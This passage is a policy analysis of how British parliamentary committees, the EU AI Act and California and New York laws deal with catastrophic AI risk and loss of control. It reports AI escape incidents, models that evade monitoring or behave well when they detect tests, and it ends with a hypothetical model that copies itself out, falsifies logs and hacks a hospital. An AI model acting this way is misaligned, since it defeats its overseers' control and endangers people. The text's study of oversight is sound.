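The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was among the first groups of legislators to hear the warning of AI extinction. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, told its members that superhuman AI was a different class of risk because it "could kill everyone". The committee had opened its inquiry in October 2022, a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT. By the following summer it had questioned 24 people and received more than 100 written submissions.

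The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), that August. The MPs, led by the Conservative Greg Clark, divided the subject into twelve challenges and put the existential one last, after bias, privacy, faked recordings and images, access to data, access to computing power, models that cannot explain their answers, open-source code, copyright, liability, jobs and international coordination.

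The wording of the list is better evidence than its order, which the committee did not call a ranking. The MPs stated eleven of the challenges as their own view, for example that AI can introduce biases and "will disrupt" jobs. They attributed the twelfth to others, writing "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", and added that if this is a possibility, governance needs to protect national security. The entry therefore turns the danger into a national security problem, although national security policy protects one country from its enemies and the loss-of-control argument concerns a danger that requires no enemy and is not limited to one country.

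Earlier in the report, the MPs had rejected a premise of that argument. They wrote that nobody should view AI as something that creates machines capable of "self-improvement and independent decisions", because people instruct a tool and use what it produces. This was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023, but it didn't address the later systems that witnesses like Cohen were talking about.

The committee did at least give extinction a heading, unlike Blumenthal and Hawley's framework a week later. It also praised the Warnock inquiry into embryo research as a precedent and asked for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the next King's Speech, the government's annual list of planned laws. The speech that November contained no AI bill.

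The committee published its final report, *Governance of AI*, in May 2024, days before Parliament dissolved for a general election. Clark introduced it by calling the "black box" problem overarching, according to the press release on Wired-Gov. His example was bias that nobody can detect while building a model, so testers have to look for it in the model's output. The MPs also argued that AI could deliver its promised benefits if the government secured the public's trust. Another committee based a 2026 report on that argument.

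### A scale that stops at a thousand deaths

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked how likely extinction is, a question American senators had not asked. It published its answer in the House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024).

The peers graded the dangers on the scale of the National Risk Register, the British government's public list of possible emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. Its top category, "catastrophic", begins above 1,000 deaths. The peers thought a catastrophe of this kind, with thousands of deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds of damage, was unlikely within three years, but they would not rule it out. They also noted that nobody had indicators that would warn if AI's capabilities began to escalate out of control.

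The scale suits the emergencies that civil servants designed it for, since a flood that kills 5,000 people calls for much the same response as one that kills 2,000. But it also puts an accident that kills 1,001 people in the same category as one that kills eight billion, which is an innocent kind of capping. The peers evidently saw the problem, because they dealt with existential risk separately.

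They judged it "almost certain" that existential risks would not appear within three years, and highly likely that none would within ten. They hoped that concern would decline as people understood the technology better and developers behaved more responsibly. They said ministers still had a duty to monitor every possibility, but should not let this distract them from AI's opportunities or from smaller, more immediate risks.

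This is the clearest case so far of legislators who understood the warning and discounted it, giving reasons and a timescale that anyone can check. The timescale is less reassuring than it sounds, because British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean roughly 80 to 90 per cent. If the peers meant the same when they called it highly likely that no existential risk would appear by 2034, they were allowing a 10 to 20 per cent chance that one would, which is about the figure that Sanders later quoted from Hinton as alarming. They probably didn't mean anything so precise, but a reader who gives the words their official meaning would not conclude that the subject could wait.

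The peers' recommendations were also stronger than their tone suggested. They asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the engineering pathways that could lead to catastrophe, with warning signs for each, and called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Press coverage reflected the tone, with ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'* reporting that the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated, that cyber attacks, terrorism and child abuse material mattered more, and that an over-cautious Britain could miss an AI "goldrush".

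The Lords debated the report in November 2024, nine months after its publication. By then an election had replaced the government it was addressed to, and Labour had come in promising binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. Also that November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would turn those companies' voluntary testing agreements into law, but two years later Britain still has no such law.

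### An institute that can only ask

The testing agreements date from November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and founded the AI Safety Institute. The leading companies agreed to let the institute examine new models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI*, citing the Commons committee's final report, says that six months later the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models. The committee called on the next government to name the companies that refused. The institute had no legal power to demand a model, so officials could do little more than embarrass those companies.

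In February 2025 Labour renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It has survived a change of governing party, and its technical work is well regarded. But no statute created it, companies give it information only voluntarily, and a minister could close it without a vote in Parliament. It therefore fails two of the four tests of durable oversight and has lasted mainly because successive prime ministers found it useful.

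MPs and peers have repeatedly asked what the institute can do. One asked in a written question in January 2026 what the government can do to delay or prohibit a model's release if the institute concludes that the model could seriously help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, began his answer with "We are optimistic about how AI will transform the lives of British people", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ten months later, a Commons committee still listed the lack of a power to halt a model among the gaps in British law.

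In April another questioner asked whether developers should need an independent safety assessment before they build systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the government believes in regulating the vast majority of systems "at the point of use", as Parallel Parliament records. He said the institute's job was to build evidence and inform government decisions. His answer makes sense for a hiring tool or a medical device, which an existing regulator can inspect where people use it, but the question was about development, before anyone uses the system. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also took place before any point of use.

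Ministers repeated the doctrine in the Commons on 20 May. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one pointed to existing regulations, new powers over illegal content from chatbots (duties like those the Online Safety Act already puts on social media), and the institute, with "some voluntary requirements on top". Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, answered that the institute's testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She wanted mandatory vetting before release, and said that even Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was calling for it. Her example was an ordinary harm, but the vetting she asked for would also cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

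Some backbenchers stated the larger danger directly. On 29 January 2026 a peer told the Lords that Dario Amodei feared AI could let individuals make biological weapons capable of killing millions or, at worst, "destroying all life on earth". The peer then quoted the government's own institute, which had written a month earlier that in the worst case models' unintended behaviour could lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". But Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the peer next said the particular concern was with the military, which narrowed a claim about AI in general to one about weapons.

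Others kept to familiar regulatory problems. At a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, said that inspectors can audit services provided by people but have no equivalent for automated tools (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He wanted to widen existing regulation and change how regulators enforce it. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second chamber, where MPs discuss issues but rarely make decisions.

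On 4 June 2026 a peer attributed the government's "regulatory squeamishness" partly to the fact that private companies develop AI, whereas government laboratories developed early nuclear technology. The peer added that while Americans worry about losing ground to China, the British worry about holding back their economy and cite the harm that regulation has done to innovation in Europe (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By then the Pope, the Archbishop of Canterbury, military chiefs and the head of MI5 had all asked for action. The peer's account of how the British answer such calls fits the ministers' answers well.

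### A ban on superintelligence and a report on human rights

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon posted his warning in America. The bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later, in a letter published by the campaign group ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They called superintelligence a "national and international security threat". The signatories included 15 former ministers, Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Robin Butler, who once led the civil service. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence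 ban, No 10 says no*).

Sobel's bill responds directly to the extinction warning by banning superintelligence before anyone has built it. The ban would affect at least one leading laboratory, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though its American parent could move the work. The harder problem is defining superintelligence, because nobody has seen one, and a company training a larger model may not know whether it will cross the line until it has done so. A workable ban would need a threshold that inspectors can measure in advance, and any such threshold will stop some harmless systems and may miss a dangerous one.

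The bill had little chance in any case. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's help. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principle, for Friday 13 November. On Fridays, a single objection can often stop a backbencher's bill.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. On 9 September, the day after he introduced his bill, the committee approved its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In the summary, members said they would concentrate on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. They wrote about deepfake sexual images, the profiling of black and minority ethnic prisoners, unfair disciplinary warnings at work and facial recognition in the street. The committee had a chance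 to go further, because its witnesses in December 2025 included Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for thinking that AI is almost certain to end humanity.

Sobel clearly understood the extinction warning, since he was trying to legislate on it that same week. But the committee's job was to report on human rights, and its other eleven members had their own concerns. King's account of jurisdiction explains the committee's focus better than any theory about what legislators can grasp. The committee could have claimed extinction as an issue, since the right to life is a human right, but its expertise and usual witnesses led it to other issues.

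Two other committees also asked ministers about AI that month. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the science committee, asked Narayan, by now the minister for AI, what the Hugging Face break-in meant for British safety rules and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), contained four questions about the break-in and then four about a possible conflict of interest involving Matt Clifford, who chaired a public research agency and had taken a lobbying job at Anthropic. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

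### Three panels on 13 October

Byrne's committee first took up AI as a question about jobs. In July 2026, as the Business and Trade Committee, it questioned three ministers in the final session of its *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). By September a reorganisation of government departments had added innovation and science to its title, which gave it a much stronger claim to examine AI safety. But it still announced its autumn session as part of its work on Britain's economic strategy for AI.

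The committee's planned questions went well beyond economics. In *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed to ask whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of deception by their models, of unauthorised copying, and of "evidence that human control may be failing". Few questions prepared by a committee in either country came as close to the warning. Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, reported that Parliament had also invited Coxon, but he was not among the witnesses on 13 October.

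The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard three one-hour panels (*AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026). The first consisted of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had testified to the US Senate two weeks earlier; Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher; Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher; and Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. The second consisted of policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic sent Lord Booth-Smith, who sits in the House of Lords and was Sunak's chief of staff when the institute was founded. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, appeared last with two senior civil servants.

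Kokotajlo told the MPs that companies were building ever more powerful systems without knowing how to control them, and that "the risk tolerance across the industry is catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He said that he had felt pressure at OpenAI "to mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling the technology dangerous, and said that whether it is dangerous "does not depend on whether you call it dangerous". Adler, who left in late 2024, said the culture might have changed since.

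This testimony matters beyond whistleblowing because, if staff at a leading company learn to avoid the word "dangerous", legislators hear a milder warning than its researchers would give each other. Altman's vague answer to Blumenthal in May 2023 could have the same cause, though Kokotajlo and Adler were speaking about employees, not their chief executive.

MPs then put this evidence directly to the companies. Byrne's summary the next day, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), mentioned warnings of catastrophic risks, "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules, and senior officials' admission that the government had not decided how or when to act. He turned the subject into an open-ended inquiry, with no single closing report, and promised to track ministers' and companies' commitments.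 This partly meets the test of regular reporting, but it depends on Byrne or a successor with the same interests.

The committee also said it would assess the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against what it heard. If the inquiry had stopped there, the warning would have been treated as a hacking problem in London, as it had been in Washington two weeks before.

### Ten gaps

Instead, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee approved a broader report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 10 November, four weeks after the hearing, and published it on 18 November. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour, two are Conservative and two are Liberal Democrat. The committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree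 about safety. It found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, some of which would matter much more than others if developers were losing control of a system.

| Gap the committee found | Use against loss of control |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Depends on where ministers put the threshold |
| No statutory access to models | High, if officials get in while a model is still in training |
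| No independent check on safety claims | High, unless models behave well because they detect the test |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | The most direct, because the July 2026 escape began inside a company |
| No safety evidence required before release | Too late for a system that escapes during testing |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Good for near misses that the company notices |
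| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Strong against a product, weaker against a system that has copied itself |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Mostly a check on misuse, since nobody can recall published model files |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Some deterrence from smaller accidents, none from extinction |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | High, because employees are likely to notice first |

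The committee followed the testimony quite closely. Kokotajlo had complained that companies tolerate too much risk, and the MPs replied that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society accepts. They took his and Adler's accounts of pressure on staff as a reason to protect whistleblowers. The fourth gap they identified is what companies do with a model before releasing it, which ministers leave out when they talk of regulating AI at the point of use.

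The MPs set out five approaches above their list of gaps and thought all five might be necessary: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention on AI safety. Penalties for misuse apply only when there is a human culprit, and digital rights would mostly help with the kinds of harm that Sobel's committee wrote about. The duty to prevent harm is more promising. British employers have been under a similar general duty since 1974, and it doesn't require legislators to foresee how an accident will happen. A developer would have to show that it had dealt with loss of control, even if no statute mentioned it. But somebody would have to enforce the duty, and the MPs said that the country's main body of experts is not a regulator.

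None of the ten gaps concerns how fast companies may advance or how capable a system they may build. In Washington, Kokotajlo had proposed cutting the share of computing power that companies spend on AI research, and Sobel wanted to ban superintelligence. The committee put off such questions and asked for evidence on the global convention that Britain might pursue through the G20 in 2027. It was reasonable to treat these as international questions, since Britain alone cannot slow companies in California or Hangzhou, but the report therefore assumes the systems will arrive and focuses on how to supervise them.

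### Safety as a way to earn trust

*Guardrails for growth* argues that safeguards help the economy. The committee reasoned that Britain will gain from AI only if firms and public services adopt it widely, that they will not adopt what they don't trust, and that incidents such as the escapes of AI agents have damaged trust. The MPs put "the prize" before "the peril" in their first chapter. They cited estimates from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. They calculated that the economy would gain up to £38 billion in extra output each year and be up to £400 billion larger after a decade. They also hoped that Britain could sell AI testing to the world.

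This was clever politics. Ministers had resisted legislation because they feared it would slow growth, and the committee used growth to argue for a power to halt models, compulsory incident reporting and outside checks on companies. Presenting regulation as good for business also gives Conservative members an argument they can support. In the US Senate, by contrast, the same concern with prosperity had led to a hearing about electricians and wetlands permits.

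The argument's weaknesses matter most for the worst danger. Trust depends on what people can see, and a model that hides its aims does not damage public confidence until it acts. A government that manages AI for the sake of trust therefore has the least reason to look for the failure that Hobbhahn described to the Senate. Trust can also rise without any gain in safety if companies get better at reassuring people. And a laboratory does not need to win customers' confidence in systems it uses only for its own research.

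The growth argument also gives ministers a reason to reject safety measures that would slow growth. If independent experts recommended holding back the next generation of models for two years, the delay might cost tens of billions of pounds on the committee's highest estimate, and a minister who had accepted safety as a means to growth would have good reason to refuse. That sum is trivial compared with an appreciable chance of extinction, but the committee had not weighed extinction against growth. Its summary mentions escaped agents and damaged trust but not human extinction, and its first chapter lists loss of control between misuse and cyber attacks.

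Still, the MPs kept far more of the warning than Clark's committee had in 2023. They no longer attributed it to "some people", and the powers they wanted would be worth having whatever reason a government gave for creating them.

### The prime minister reads out a letter

Byrne raised loss of control with Burnham himself on 30 November, at a session of the Liaison Committee, the group of select committee chairs that questions prime ministers. He noted that some companies had begun to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". In reply, Burnham read from a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It was highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according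 to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The prime minister was now treating AI self-improvement as a near prospect, though in 2023 a Commons committee had told readers not to think of AI as capable of it.

Burnham's next evidence was about hacking. More AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November, he said, than in the previous six months combined. He didn't want to alarm anybody or suggest that "all is doom". But he did not let hacking replace the danger that Byrne had raised, as Hawley had in September. He said that humans had to remain in control, and he proposed four principles to start an international conversation:

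- people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong, and intervene
- developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts, possibly based inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage risks
- AI should serve good ends, with the benefits as large as possible and models kept from bad actors

Byrne said these principles echoed his committee's report, and they largely do. Burnham did not say who would have the power to intervene or whether Parliament would legislate. He presented the principles as a basis for "global guardrails" during Britain's G20 year, and said the laboratories themselves had told him intervention was needed.

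Byrne was then trying to obtain information from one of those laboratories, Anthropic. The testing group METR had examined how Anthropic used AI in its own research, and Anthropic had removed parts of the published report. Byrne asked for the full text. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) is the company's reply, dated 4 December. In it Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, said that the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She agreed that METR's findings were serious and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to verify. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

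White's letter also mentioned that Amodei had just proposed a "speed limit on recursive self-improvement", which is stronger than any of the committee's ten headings. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He said that her reasoning reinforced the concern that companies put competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December. White has a point that publishing the passages could help other companies go faster, but that is no reason not to show them privately to MPs. If the statutory access that the committee had recommended had been in place, officials would not have needed to ask.

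The government has until about the middle of January to reply to the committee's report. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave part of the answer early, on a BBC programme on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models because American and Chinese companies dominate the field and might withhold their technology if Britain regulated alone. The committee had also recognised that most of the leading developers are beyond Britain's reach, but it concluded that the country needed legal powers because it could not rely on their cooperation.

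## Laws that define catastrophe: the EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The European Union and California had already taken the risk of regulating alone that Jonathan Reynolds wanted to avoid. The EU wrote catastrophic AI risk into binding law in 2024 and California did so in 2025, though neither law mentions extinction. Their legislators had to decide how powerful a model must be, and how bad an accident, before a company has any obligation to the public, which hearings can leave open.

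### A product law meets ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law that sorted AI systems by use. A few uses, such as social scoring by governments, would be illegal. "High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or marking exams, would require documentation, human oversight and checks before sale. Most other uses would carry few duties or none. This design suits software with one purpose, but a model that can both mark exams and write malware cannot be sorted by use.

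ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still amending the proposal. Members therefore already had a bill when the new problem arrived, as Kingdon advises in his account of policy windows. On 14 June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28. The position placed duties on developers of "foundation models" regardless of how the models were used. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and involve independent experts. These duties were the same for all foundation models, with no separate class for the most powerful.

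That November the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on models. In December negotiators agreed on a compromise that gave every developer of a general-purpose model fairly light duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy, and gave developers of models with "systemic risk" heavier ones.

### A definition without a body count

The EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' wide reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole".

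The definition refers to the market because the EU passed the Act mainly under its power to harmonise the internal market. Its legislators therefore described even very large dangers partly as market effects, much as a congressional committee describes them in terms of the subjects it oversees. The definition is also broad, since it has no minimum number of deaths, requires no culprit, and covers harm that builds up slowly. It would cover a model that helped to kill everyone in Europe, and might cover one that spread enough disinformation.

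The comparison with the most advanced models is odder because it makes risk relative. The best model always qualifies, even if it is harmless, while a model that could help design a pathogen might no longer qualify on capability once its rivals overtake it. Legislators partly fixed this problem by adding a fixed numerical threshold.

### Counting operations

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations) to train it. Developers can estimate the total before they start, because training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word fragment the model reads.

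Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters that reads 15 trillion word fragments:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

This model's training takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold of 10²⁵ but well below California's 10²⁶. Ten thousand chips, each managing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete it in about 52 days. If the developer then used another 9 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores, the total would reach 1.08 × 10²⁶ and California's law would apply too.

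The number only creates a presumption, which developers may contest with evidence about what their model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. Its guidelines set a much lower threshold for ordinary general-purpose models, 10²³ operations for those that generate language, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

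### Duties, a recital and a code

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four main duties for developers above the threshold. They must test the model, including by attacking it; assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from development; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and protect the model against theft. A single death or serious harm to property can make an incident serious.

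None of these articles mentions losing control of an AI system. That danger appears in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties themselves. The European Commission's *Recital 110* mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves. The same sentence includes biological weapons, discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, which makes it a long example of listing. It ends with a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", the largest disaster the recital names, though its examples are explicitly not exhaustive.

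Loss of control gained a firmer place in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code reduces the recital's list to four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is very close to the danger in the extinction warnings. During the drafting, some members of Parliament protested that narrowing the list would make it optional to assess ordinary harms to rights. The experts kept the unfamiliar danger and gave familiar ones lower priority, the reverse of what most committees have done.

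The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, examine models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

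EU legislators amended the Act just before this date. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they postponed most rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. The rules on systemic risk therefore became enforceable sixteen months before the rules on hiring software, although the Act was originally meant for such systems as hiring software.

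On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after the escapes of OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and added that the Commission could withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Act's 60-member scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). That month the press reported that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had entered three outside organisations' systems without permission. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient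 (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

These are much better questions than most legislators have asked, and officials can fine a company that doesn't answer them. It is less clear whether the AI Office can do much with the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A think tank cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

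The more serious problem is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and in internal testing at OpenAI, so Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded that the Act's reporting duty probably did not apply. He pointed out that the most demanding tests always take place before release, and that aviation has independent investigators who cover test flights too. Others read the exemption more narrowly. According to MLex (2026), it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear what happens when a contained test stops being contained. The non-profit Apollo Research has argued that using a model inside a company can count as putting it into service. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act anyway, according to a story linked in Euractiv's *L'UE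 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Another company may rely on Küsters's reading and not report a similar incident.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was more ambitious than anything in the EU Act. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have had to build in the ability to shut it down completely, and they would have been barred from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or an AI acting with little human oversight.

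The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee defended the bill in its analysis, complaining of "commentary, consternation, and misconception" and calling the requirements "not onerous". It also wanted further work on the enforcement provisions, the whistleblower protections and a proposed Board of Frontier Models. As the workability reading predicts, the legislators accepted the danger and argued about who would enforce what.

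Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. The second objection echoed IBM, which had urged the Senate in 2023 to regulate AI by use.

Newsom then appointed a group of experts, who in June 2025 recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener rebuilt a smaller bill, SB 53, around those ideas.

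### How SB 53 shrank, and where it grew

Committee analyses from 2025 show what legislators changed on the way to the final law.

| Provision | Earlier 2025 versions | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| What counts as one event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Outside audits | Compulsory from 2030 | Not compulsory |
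| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change key definitions | Attorney General, for "large developer" | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

The audit requirement and the 100-person figure come from an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the "scheme, or course of conduct" wording comes from MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. An analysis in California Legislature records lists the late concessions, including the lower penalty. The committee reported that trade associations still opposed the bill in September unless legislators amended it further, but noted that some groups might not have caught up with the latest changes.

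Halving the number of casualties seems to make the test stricter, but it probably matters less than the loss of the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", because a model that could plausibly kill 51 people could usually kill 101. An AI that killed ten people in each of twenty separate attacks would have met the earlier test, but may not meet the later one.

### What the California law requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI. A catastrophic risk, in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or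 more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Paul Ohm told the Senate in 2026 that criminal law assumes a human offender, and the second item avoids part of that problem. Of all the provisions in these laws, the third item responds most directly to the extinction warning, because it requires no crime, enemy or defective product. In its findings, the legislature also named loss of control as a possible result of malfunction.

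SB 53 defines companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations as "frontier developers" and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue over $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. They must explain how they manage risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of these internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Covering internal use is an advance on regulating AI "at the point of use", the approach British ministers prefer.

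Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Such incidents include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

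SB 53 also addresses part of Helen Toner's complaint to the Senate by protecting employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even when the company has broken no law. The protections cover only staff whose job involves safety incidents, so other employees who discovered such a danger would have to rely on older law.

The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised report on incidents every year, starting on 1 January 2027. On paper, SB 53 meets most of the tests of durable oversight because it creates a legal duty, gives officials information and requires them to report on a schedule. It has not yet been through a change of majority. The more immediate threat is Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

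### New York

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version set the threshold for catastrophe at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and it banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's, requiring incident reports within 72 hours, and assigned oversight to a new office in its financial regulator. Legislators in both states agreed on a definition of catastrophe but dropped the rule that would have stopped companies from risking one.

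### One escape under both laws

Suppose a Californian company with €4 billion in annual revenue sells a model in Europe and is developing its successor, which has used 2 × 10²⁶ operations so far. During an internal test of programming skill, the successor copies itself to rented servers, alters the company's logs to hide the transfer, and breaks into the computers of a hospital group in Lyon to use their processing power. The ambulance dispatch system fails overnight, three patients die, and the damage totals €40 million. The company's engineers notice nine days later.

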